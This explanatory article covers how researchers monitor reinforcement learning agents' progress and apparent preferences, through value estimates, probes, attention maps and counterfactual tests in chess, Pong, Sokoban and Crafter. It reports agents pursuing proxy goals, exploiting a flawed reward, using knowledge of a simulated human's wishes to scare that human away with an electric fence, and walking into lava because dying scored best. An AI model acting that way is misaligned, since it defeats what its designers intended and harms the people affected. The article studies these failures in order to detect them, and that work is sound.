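# Monitoring a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Progress and Preferences During Training

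## What reinforcement learning trains and what can be observed while it runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Developers have used the method to build programs that play chess and video games, teach simulated robots to walk, and train language models.

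In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a rule that assigns reward, and the agent finds behaviour that earns it, so the designer doesn't have to specify the behaviour. Rising reward shows that the agent has found some behaviour that works, but it is harder to tell which features of the world that behaviour is aimed at and what the agent would do if those features moved. Researchers have looked for other evidence of this that training produces, most of which makes sense only with some knowledge of how reinforcement learning works.

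### Reward, return and value

The policy is the part of the agent that picks actions. In a tiny game it can be a table with one row per situation, but in most modern agents it is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each available action. Early in training, those probabilities are close to random.

A single reward is a poor guide to a single action, since a good chess move may pay off only forty moves later. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode (one complete run of the task) and counts later rewards for less:

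G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. In an example from Murphy's (2024) book-length survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This small difference is enough to favour the quicker route.

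The value of a situation s is the return that the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s and follow the current policy]

The E stands for an average over all random outcomes, including the policy's own random choices. A Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) gives the advantage of action a, which is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would do on average.

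Two features of this definition matter for inferring an agent's goals from its value estimates. The first is that a value depends on the "current policy", so it predicts how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now. A beginner's winning position can have a value near zero because the beginner would fail to win from it. That value can rise tenfold later in training even though neither the position nor the reward rule has changed.

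The other feature is the discount, γ. Murphy describes a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward of 1. In the middle square, with γ at 0.9, the best achievable Q-value is 0.9 for stepping down and 0.73 for stepping up, since the agent can still turn round. With γ at 1, both values are 1 because the agent can reach the lower exit either way. With γ at 0, both are 0. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so the designer's choice of γ alone determines whether the Q-values look like a clear preference or like indifference.

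### One update in numbers

The agent doesn't know the true values, so it has to estimate them from experience. The slow way is to play each episode to its end and add up the rewards. Sutton (1988) described a faster method, temporal-difference learning, and explained it with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicting Saturday's weather can correct Monday's prediction on Tuesday, using Tuesday's prediction, without waiting for Saturday.

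The agent does the same with neighbouring situations. It moves from s to the next situation s′, collects a reward r, and computes the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value it predicted and the value implied one step later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves the old estimate towards the new information by a small fraction of the difference, called the step size. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, V(s′) is 0.8, the reward is 0, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The value implied by the next situation is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the new V(s) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. If the agent makes the same transition again and V(s′) has not changed, the error falls to 0.198 and the estimate rises to about 0.542.

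The reward in this step was zero, but the estimate still rose because the next situation looked better than the old estimate had implied. Over thousands of passes, updates like this one spread the effect of a reward at the end of an episode back to the estimates for situations long before it. They also spread errors, so if 0.8 was too high for s′, V(s) now contains part of that mistake.

### The critic and the policy

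Many agents learn both a policy, or actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value. Methods that train both are called actor-critic. The most widely used is probably proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

In each round of PPO, several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record what happened. The training procedure uses this record and the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for each action taken. The simplest version of the advantage is the temporal-difference error. An error of +0.22 means that things went better than the critic predicted, so the action gets some credit. PPO usually adds the errors of the following steps too, each with a smaller weight. The procedure then raises the probability of actions with positive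 advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It also adjusts the critic's estimates towards the returns that followed.

A limit keeps each round of training from changing the policy too much. If the policy gave an action a probability of 0.30 and the action turned out well, the usual setting stops rewarding increases beyond 0.36, which is 20% higher. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with the 20% limit averaged 0.82. The version without a limit averaged −0.39, which was below zero because it did far worse than random on one task.

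The critic affects the agent only by shaping the policy during training. The policy alone chooses actions, so deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays. The two may share part of a network or be separate networks, as they were in the robotics tests. They do not have to respond to the same features of a scene.

Q-learning agents, by contrast, have no separate policy network. The agent computes a Q-value for every available action and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest, so a change in a Q-value can change its next action. Reading value estimates as a sign of what an agent is pursuing therefore requires knowing which kind of agent produced them.

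### How well it is doing, and what it is after

Standard tools let a supervisor see how well the agent is doing during training. *Logger*, a documentation page for the popular training library Stable-Baselines3, defines the metrics displayed during a run. They include the mean reward per episode, which gives the reward curve when plotted over time, and the success rate, for tasks where success is clearly defined. The value loss measures how far the critic's estimates are from the returns it is meant to predict. Explained variance measures the critic's accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing zero.

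Even these figures measure different things. In the sample PPO run on that page, the explained variance is 0.999 while the mean training reward is −227 per episode, so the critic predicts the returns almost perfectly even though they are negative. Similarly, a low value loss is a good sign for the critic but may not indicate how well the agent is performing.

Supervisors can get more detail by measuring success on each task separately and by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the agent frozen at one moment of training. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did both in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. By ten million steps, the agent gathered wood in every episode. It grew and ate a plant in only 3.3% of episodes at a billion steps, and in 52.8% at a hundred billion. These results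 track the agent's progress carefully, but they measure only what it can do.

A perfect score may not show what the agent is learning to pursue. For example, a delivery robot in a simulated warehouse might earn a reward of 1 for reaching the green door, which is in the north wall in every training episode. Robot A learns to look for the green door, while Robot B learns to go north until it meets a wall with a door in it. Both reward curves climb from zero to 1 and stay there. With γ at 0.99, both critics correctly estimate a value of about 0.86 when the robot is fifteen steps from the door. Temporal-difference errors fall towards zero in both runs.

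Now suppose someone moves the green door to the east wall and puts a grey one in the north. Robot A turns east. Robot B goes to the grey door, avoiding every shelf, and earns nothing. Robot B was pursuing a proxy goal, "go north", which went along with reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure, known as goal misgeneralization. No amount of extra training with the green door in the north would have distinguished the two robots, because they behave differently only out of distribution, in situations of a kind that training did not contain.

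The warehouse reward was correct, so that problem differs from a badly written reward, though the two are easy to confuse. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The fault there is in the reward, because the agent is doing exactly what the reward encourages.

Reward curves can sometimes give evidence of an agent's goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in two stages, with a different goal in each. Reward often dropped at the switch and then recovered quickly. For some pairs of goals it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agents had already generalised to in the first stage. The absence of a drop is evidence of what those agents had come to pursue, but it could be observed only when the goal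 changed. The paper charts the agents' preferences for colours and shapes separately from the reward curves.

### Signals, and the word "preference"

Besides reward, researchers have drawn on five kinds of signal:

- Value estimates, from a critic or as Q-values, which an observer can record at any checkpoint and compare before and after a counterfactual test (changing one thing in a situation and holding the rest fixed).
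- Temporal-difference errors, which pick out the moments when events went better or worse than the estimates implied.
- Internal activity, the numbers inside the network as it runs, from which a probe (a small model trained for the purpose) can read a given piece of information, such as the position of an object.
- Choices between options, where the experimenter puts two possible goals within reach and records which one the agent goes to.
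- Written reasoning, the text that a language model produces on the way to an answer or action.

People loosely use "preference" to mean at least three different things. The first is a critic giving one situation a higher value than another. Naderi and colleagues use a critic's predictions in this way to probe "what an agent values about the world". The second is a pattern inside the network that represents a goal, such as activity that tracks a green door. The third is behaviour, such as going to the green door when the agent could also go to another door. Strictly, a preference is what an agent tends to bring about when it could bring about something else. A value estimate or an internal pattern is evidence of a preference, and the evidence is stronger the more closely it is tied to what the policy does.

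The values of situations can be less closely tied to an agent's behaviour than they seem. Murphy recounts a 1999 theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to help an agent learn. Suppose the designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. The best behaviour stays the same, but the value of each situation under that behaviour falls by Φ(s). For example, if room A has a value of 0.5 and room B 0.7, setting Φ to 0 for A and 0.4 for B changes the values to 0.5 and 0.3. Room A now has the higher value, yet the agent should visit the rooms exactly as before, because the bonus for entering B makes up for its lower value.

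Different policies can also have the same value function. Murphy points out that this is true by definition when a task has several optimal policies. Suppose the warehouse has two equally rewarding green doors, and every episode starts at a spot equally far from both. Two robots learn to take the shortest way to the nearer door and differ only where the distances are equal, where one goes left and the other goes right. Accurate critics for the two robots would give identical estimates at every spot on the floor, even though the robots move in different directions at the first step.

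## AlphaZero: following what a chess program came to value

Chess is convenient for studying how an agent's value estimates develop, because the reward is simple and people have argued for centuries about what makes a position good. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, yet it came to beat top human players and the previous generation of chess programs. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined copies of its network saved during training to find which familiar chess ideas had appeared in it, and when. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007.

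AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, with no separate reward for queens, pawns or a safe king. So if its value estimate rises when the king is safe, it must have learned that link through self-play.

### How AlphaZero uses its value estimate

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each move, which McGrath and colleagues call the prior, and a value estimate. The value estimate is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game, with 1 meaning a certain win.

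AlphaZero picks a move by simulating possible continuations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and shifting its choice towards moves that lead to better positions. Training then adjusts the prior towards the outcome of this search, and the value estimate towards the final result of the game. In this study, training lasted a million steps, and every 1,000 steps the newest network replaced the one generating games.

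A finished PPO agent plays without its critic, but AlphaZero uses value estimates at every move, so changing them can change how it plays. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search. The move probabilities they report are where AlphaZero's search starts, and the move it plays may differ.

### Probing for chess concepts

A network's internal activity is a long list of unlabeled numbers. To look for a chess idea in it, the researchers had to write the idea as a function that turns a position into a number. The function for "bishop pair" gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others give a range of values, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into its code. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

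The researchers then took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, ran them through the network and recorded the activity after each of its 20 blocks of layers. For each concept they trained a probe, which is just a weighted sum of those numbers:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations at one depth in the network. Training sets the probe's weights w and constant b to bring ĉ as close as possible to the true value of the concept, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The network doesn't change while the probe is trained.

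The researchers trained a separate probe for every concept at every depth and checkpoint, and scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average (or, for yes-or-no concepts, tossing a coin). They plotted the scores for each concept against training time and depth, and call the result a what–when–where plot.

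A high score means little without a comparison, because the probe might compute the concept directly from the board. The plots contain two comparisons. At depth zero the probe's input is only the raw position, and at training step zero it is the activity of a network with random weights. If the score later rises above both, training must have made the concept easier to read from the network's activity.

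For many concepts the score stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. After that it rose steeply with depth over the early blocks and levelled off at around the tenth. One concept that needs a little foresight, whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, kept getting easier to read throughout the network.

Some scores fell again as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder, and its measure of material (the pieces each side has left) became less readable in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero's way of assessing threats may have moved away from Stockfish's formula. The drop doesn't show that it was forgetting about threats, since it was getting stronger at the time.

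McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White too much, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish can ignore a pending capture when it scores a position, because its search goes deeper during exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network apparently has to look ahead to some extent.

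A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A commentator on the preprint, in *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write the concepts as code. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) partly addressed this limit by searching AlphaZero's activity for concepts without defining them in advance, using the program's training history to choose complex positions. The researchers tested whether each concept was informative by checking whether another AI agent could learn it. They then made puzzles from the concepts and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters. This method can find ideas that people lack, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

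### What the value estimate depended on

Finding a concept in the network doesn't show that it affects the value estimate. To study that, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the value estimate from human concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are now the concepts themselves, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The researchers refitted the weights at each checkpoint.

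They started with piece counts. Suppose the fit gives a weight of 0.2 to a pawn and 0.6 to a knight. A player who is one knight ahead and one pawn behind gets tanh(0.6 − 0.2), or about 0.38. Dividing both weights by the pawn's gives 1 and 3, the values beginners learn. In the real fits, all the piece weights moved towards their conventional values and had roughly reached them after 128,000 steps.

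Next they used six broader scores from Stockfish. Material and space (control of the board) were the first whose weights reliably differed from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps, and their weights did not grow much until about 32,000, when many of the probe scores also jumped.

The sixth score, imbalance, adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. Its weight rose slightly at 32,000 steps but soon returned to about zero. Probes could predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one. So the network computed something related to imbalance but made little or no use of it in judging positions.

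These weights describe correlations. A positive weight on mobility means that, among positions with equal scores on the other five concepts, AlphaZero's value estimate tended to be higher where the player had more mobility. The cause could be another feature that usually accompanies mobility. Changing one feature and recording how the value responds, as Naderi and colleagues did in Crafter, gives better evidence of what the estimate depends on. Even if mobility itself raises the estimate, the estimate is a prediction of winning, so this would not show that AlphaZero values mobility for its own sake.

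As a separate check, Kramnik studied games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version from 16,000, which in his view valued pieces only crudely. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step one 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik thought the main difference was king safety, since the earlier version underestimated attacks on its king and overestimated its own attacks. This matches the order in the fitted weights, where material came before king safety.

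### Opening moves and human history

Opening moves are closer to a preference in the strict sense, because the program could choose otherwise. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out AlphaZero's first-move probabilities were. The entropy started at 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), which corresponds to an equal probability for each of White's 20 possible first moves. After a million training steps it was 2.86 bits, about the same as for an even choice among seven moves.

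Human players' first moves instead became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800 the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits in top-level play. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

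AlphaZero's opening preferences narrowed abruptly. Its first-move probabilities stayed nearly even for 25,000 steps, then shifted towards the king's pawn opening within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. By 60,000 steps, four of Black's 20 replies to that opening shared 80% of the probability, up from 20% at the start. Material and mobility were gaining weight in the value estimate over the same period. The researchers suggest that the network needed those concepts before it could recognise good openings, but their evidence is the timing.

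AlphaZero's preferences also differed between training runs. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times, changing only the random starting point. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good, a pawn move and a knight move called the Berlin defence. Two runs gave the pawn move 86% and 89% of the probability, and the other two gave the Berlin defence 89% and 93%.

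The reward did not determine these strong preferences, much as with the two warehouse robots that turned opposite ways when the doors were equally far away. Someone who saw only one run might mistake its choice for a discovery about chess. McGrath and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the preference AlphaZero developed late in training for opening with the queen's pawn, since self-play consists of quick games with added randomness.

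### Attention in three versions of Pong

Writing down chess concepts takes a lot of expert knowledge. In *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) used a method that needs only a list of the objects on the screen. Their agents played Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

The method starts from the agent's chosen action and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the credit for the result among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The agent's "attention" to an object is the average of the nonzero shares among that object's pixels. A second measure records which combinations of objects individual neurons respond to.

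The researchers built three versions of Pong. The first was the ordinary game. The second added another ball that had no effect on the reward. In the third, the extra ball gave a reward of 1 when the agent hit it and −1 when the agent missed. They trained 50 agents on each version and tracked the attention of ten agents per version throughout training.

The agent's attention developed in the same order in all three games. It was scattered at first, then settled on the ball or balls, later extended to the opponent's paddle, and finally reached the agent's own paddle. The score rose markedly during that last phase. Beylier and colleagues suggest that attention goes first to objects whose movements are most clearly connected with reward, such as a ball passing a paddle.

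To compare attention with behaviour, they sent both balls towards the agent so that they arrived together, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. They repeated this with 100 different pairs of paths. Agents from the second game mostly went for the ball that earned reward, but they still paid some attention to the worthless one and sometimes chased it. The reward curve did not reveal this, because their training scores were optimal. Agents from the third game slightly favoured the extra ball in both attention and choice.

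In the third game, some agents' choices changed with the score on the screen. The game ended when the agent reached 41 points, and some agents favoured the first ball until they had nearly 40, then switched to the extra one. A single figure for each agent's preference would not show this switch. The link between attention and choice also comes mainly from a difference between two groups of agents trained on different rewards, so the reward could have shaped both without one causing the other.

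Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether agents use what they attend to. They trained agents with four algorithms on Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out a wall of bricks. Agents trained with two forms of Q-learning ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and a similar actor-critic method.

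When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost nearly all their score, while the other agents were barely affected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any agent. One of the Q-learning methods had scored about as well as the actor-critic agents in the normal game, so its score did not reveal the weakness.

Attention maps can also differ between parts of the same agent. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which mapped attention at several points in training, found that the regions most important to the actor were generally very different from those most important to the critic.

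### From representing a preference to having it

Finding accurate information about X in an agent's network does not show that the agent cares about X, even when X is something like "the human is content". *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) provides a good test of that inference, although Wichers's aim was to extract an agent's knowledge of human preferences and use it to build a better reward.

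The agent in this study earned reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them back, which reduced the agent's reward. The agent could press another button to switch on an electric fence, which scared the human away. Running the fence reduced the reward at every step, so the best strategy was to switch it on just before the human got angry.

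Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from the agent's internal activity whether the human's preferences were satisfied. It reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of ranking a randomly chosen satisfied case above a randomly chosen unsatisfied one. Guessing would give 0.5. A classifier given only the game image scored 0.80, one given the agent's Q-values scored 0.79, and the best single neuron scored 0.88.

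Wichers also trained agents that lost no reward when the human took apples. The classifier scored 0.79 from their activity, about the same as the 0.78 it scored from the image. So the first agent seems to have represented the human's mood because its reward depended on that mood.

But that agent used the information to work out when to drive the human off with an electric fence. It represented the human's preference and acted against it. The classifier's score would presumably be just as high for an agent that used the same information to leave the human some apples. An observer would have to see what each agent did with the information to tell them apart.

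The gain in accuracy may also be fragile. Another team later tried to extend the result, had little success, and dropped the idea. In a version of the same apple game, a classifier built on the agent's network scored 0.91, against 0.89 for one trained on the game's observations. In a task based on the shooting game Doom, where the classifier had to predict whom a simulated human was attacking, both scored 0.82. Activity in an agent's network can help only when the answer is hard to work out from the raw observations, and these tasks may have been too easy.

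An agent may start using a concept to win long after information about it first appears in the network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that played Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides, using both probes and positions in which the agent needed a concept to win. The network seemed to hold partial information early on about one concept, a way of linking two pieces called the bridge, but the agent could not act on it until about 60% of the way through training.

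### Changing the plan inside the network

Probes provide stronger evidence when researchers can also edit what the probes find. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route.

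Each probe contains a list of weights for each answer, such as "left" or "never". Bush and colleagues added these weights to the network's activity to make it represent a different route. In levels where the agent normally took a short path over a long one, they marked the short path as "never" and the start of the long one with the correct direction. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Edits to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time. Equally large edits from untrained probes had average success rates of only 4% to 34%.

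They also followed the plans through training, at checkpoints every million moves for the first 50 million. They had to train new probes each time, because the probes predict the agent's own future moves and those change as it learns. At each checkpoint, they counted how many more puzzles the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps before starting. The agent gained more from the extra time at checkpoints where the probes decoded its plans more accurately.

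The Sokoban study therefore gives a causal link between what a probe reads and what the agent does, which the AlphaZero study did not. However, the researchers edited the agent's route. In the successful trials the agent took the longer route and still pushed every box onto a target, so the edits changed how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself. *200 COP in MI*, a 2022 list of open problems that praised the AlphaZero work, asked whether such systems learn internal representations of goals and whether anyone could identify them. The Sokoban probes do not answer that, since an agent could plan routes to the targets without representing "boxes on targets" as its aim.

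## Crafter: testing a critic's judgments at successive checkpoints

The Sokoban researchers changed the activity inside a network and recorded what the agent did next. Naderi and colleagues instead changed only the input to the critic of their Crafter agent. They took situations the agent had met, altered a detail such as whether a diamond was in view, and recorded how the value estimate changed. They then reran some of these counterfactual tests on checkpoints from across the training run to find out when the critic had learned particular rules of the game.

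### The game and its rewards

Crafter generates a new world of grassland, forests, lakes and caves for every episode. The world is 64 by 64 squares, but the player sees only the nine by seven squares around it. The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe, fight zombies and skeletons, and collect materials for tools.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game Crafter with 22 achievements. Some are simple, such as collecting wood or drinking from a lake, and others require earlier achievements. To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which it must make from wood, coal and iron beside a table and a furnace. Building the furnace takes stone, and mining stone takes a wood pickaxe.

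The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeating it. It also receives −0.1 for each health point it loses and +0.1 for each one it recovers. Health falls when a monster hits the player or when food, water or energy runs out. Because health is capped at 9 points, the health rewards over an episode can total no less than −0.9, which is smaller in size than the reward for one achievement. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner added no separate penalty for dying, because the reward already penalised lost health.

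Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced this version in *Craftax* and trained a PPO agent in it for a billion steps. That agent reliably completed every achievement except two. It collected a diamond only some of the time, and it almost never ate a plant, which requires planting a sapling and returning many hundreds of steps later, when it is ripe. Naderi and colleagues' agent still had trouble with the same two after training for a hundred times as long.

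Most of their tests use the checkpoint at ten billion steps, after which further training helped less. They recorded this agent playing 10,000 new episodes and took their test situations from those recordings.

### An expected ordering, step by step

A critic that had learned only that diamonds go together with reward would give a higher value whenever a diamond was in view. But the player can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe, so a critic that had learned the rule should respond to the combination. Naderi and colleagues test for this with what they call an expected ordering:

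1. They choose the situations. From each episode in which the agent collected a diamond, they took the moment just before it did so for the first time, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. There were 3,504 of these. They dropped 21 in which the agent also carried the materials for another iron pickaxe, since it could simply have replaced the one they were about to remove.
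2. They make the altered versions. Each of the remaining 3,483 situations gets four versions, with and without the pickaxe and with and without the diamond. To remove the diamond, they turn every visible diamond square into stone. Everything else stays the same.
3. They write down the order they expect. Here, the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe should have a higher value than each of the other three.
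4. They run the critic, with its weights frozen, on all four versions.
5. They count the situations in which the values came out in the expected order, and divide by the total.

The diamond ordering held in 3,330 of the 3,483 situations, or 95.61%. The table gives the results of all six tests. Its last column gives the expected score of a critic that assigns random values, and this score differs from test to test.

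| Test | Expected ordering | Situations | Success rate | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory swap | Late-game inventory below early-game inventory, in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
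| Water | Visible water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | about 23% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | about 23% |

The plant test has the highest score and is the easiest to pass, since it compares only two versions. Changing the ripe plant to an unripe one lowered the value by 0.652 on average. This is less than the full reward of 1, probably in part because an unripe plant may still ripen.

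In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the agent was one action away from the reward. The results therefore show that the critic could predict an imminent reward, but not how it would value a more distant one, such as a diamond on the other side of a lake.

A critic could also pass the diamond test without having learned that the diamond and the pickaxe work together. Suppose it added 0.5 to its estimate for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, whatever else was there. It would still rank the version with both highest. This explanation is less likely here because extra items in the inventory generally lowered this critic's estimates. If the pickaxe always lowered the value, a critic that added up the parts would rank the diamond without the pickaxe first. Still, a more direct test would compare how much value the diamond adds when the agent has the pickaxe and when it doesn't.

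The water and food tests make that kind of comparison. For water, the researchers started from moments five steps before the agent drank. They set health to 2 or 9 and the internal water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or turned it into grass. They measured how much the water adds by subtracting the value without water in view from the value with it. They expected this difference to be positive and largest when health was 2 and the water level was 0.

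The critic's estimates reflected thirst and hunger more reliably than low health. In 98.47% of situations, water added more value when the agent was thirsty than when it wasn't (with health at 2). Water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of situations (with the water level at 0). The corresponding figures for food were 99.82% and 83.53%.

The expected effect of health may itself be partly wrong. A player would want water most when close to death, but the expected reward from having water may not always follow that pattern. An agent with two health points left can lose only another 0.2 in health penalties, while an agent with nine can lose 0.9. Dying sooner would also deprive the agent of any achievements it might still have completed, but late in an episode there may be few of those.

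### Why a fuller inventory lowers the value

In one episode, the critic's estimates started high, dropped quickly and then stayed near zero, apart from a brief rise when the agent found a diamond at step 610. The agent had completed nearly all the other achievements by step 300. Because the agent has no memory, the critic must have estimated the remaining reward from something in the current observation, and the researchers suspected it was the inventory.

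To check, they started with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another. The estimate generally fell. They then took two observations from each of the 10,000 episodes, one a fifth and the other four-fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the late inventory gave a lower estimate in both scenes. The swap changed only the 12 inventory entries, so the inventory itself must have lowered the estimate.

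The critic's value estimates are highest when the agent owns nothing, yet the agent spends the first few hundred steps of each episode filling its inventory, so the estimates are not its preferences. They fall as the inventory fills because value counts only future rewards. If a state is worth 5 just after the agent mines its first iron, the state just before was worth about 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, because the reward for the iron was still to come. An accurate critic's estimate therefore has to fall by about 1 each time the agent completes an achievement, however well the agent is doing.

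### Rerunning the tests on earlier checkpoints

To see when the critic had learned a rule, the researchers ran the critic from each saved checkpoint on the same test situations. They plotted the share of situations in which the expected ordering held next to the share of episodes in which the agent completed the achievement. The critic's score on a test could be noisy until the agent began to succeed at the matching achievement, and then it rose.

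The noise is unsurprising, because the critic had had almost no chance to learn what happens when an agent with an iron pickaxe faces a diamond. According to the training log, at ten million steps the agent made an iron pickaxe in 0.0% of episodes and collected a diamond in 0.0%. The critic's score at that stage also need not be close to 25%. The researchers make the same edit in every situation, so if an untrained critic happens to respond to the symbol for a diamond with a slightly higher value, it may do so in thousands of situations at once, and an early score of 80% could arise by chance from a few of its weights.

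A low score early in training may also be correct, because a policy that never mines diamonds gains nothing from standing in front of one. So when the score rises, the critic may be learning the rule, or the policy may be getting better at using the diamond, and probably both are true.

The agent learned the achievements at very different times. It collected iron in 0.9% of episodes at ten million steps, 76.5% at a hundred million and 93.4% at a billion. It collected a diamond in 0.7% of episodes at a hundred million steps, 14.9% at a billion, 30.5% at ten billion and 41.7% at a hundred billion. These rates are rough. All the figures logged at ten billion steps are consistent with a sample of 59 episodes, and in 10,000 new episodes from that checkpoint the agent collected a diamond 35.0% of the time, not 30.5%.

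At ten billion steps, the critic passed the diamond test 95.61% of the time, while the agent got a diamond in about a third of its episodes. The two figures measure different things, because every test situation came from an episode in which the agent had already found a diamond and made the right pickaxe. Comparing them can help a supervisor work out what is holding an agent back. Here, the critic reliably recognised a diamond the agent could mine, so the agent's difficulty lay earlier, in finding one or surviving long enough.

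### Why the agent walked into lava

In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the agent died by walking into lava, which kills the player at once. This happened in 78.0% of the episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond and in 64.2% of the others.

The reward scheme explains why. Naderi and colleagues report that stepping into lava brings no negative reward in this version of the game, whereas a slow death brings −0.1 for each health point lost. In the original game's code (Hafner, 2021), a player who has run out of food, water or energy loses a health point about every 16 steps. With γ at 0.99, losing all nine points at that rate gives a discounted return of about −0.44 from the outset, compared with 0 for the lava.

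The agent could drink instead, but once it has no achievements left to complete, it gains nothing by surviving. The only positive reward left is for recovering health, which it must lose first. In the original code, recovering a point of health takes 26 steps, so losing one now and then recovering it gives a return of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁶, or about −0.023. The best possible return is zero, which the agent can get immediately by entering the lava.

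About six in ten of the lava deaths came in episodes without a diamond, so the agent was often giving up a possible reward of 1 as well. But discounting made later rewards small. A diamond the agent was certain to reach in 200 steps would be worth only 0.13, and a plant it could eat in 500 steps less than 0.01.

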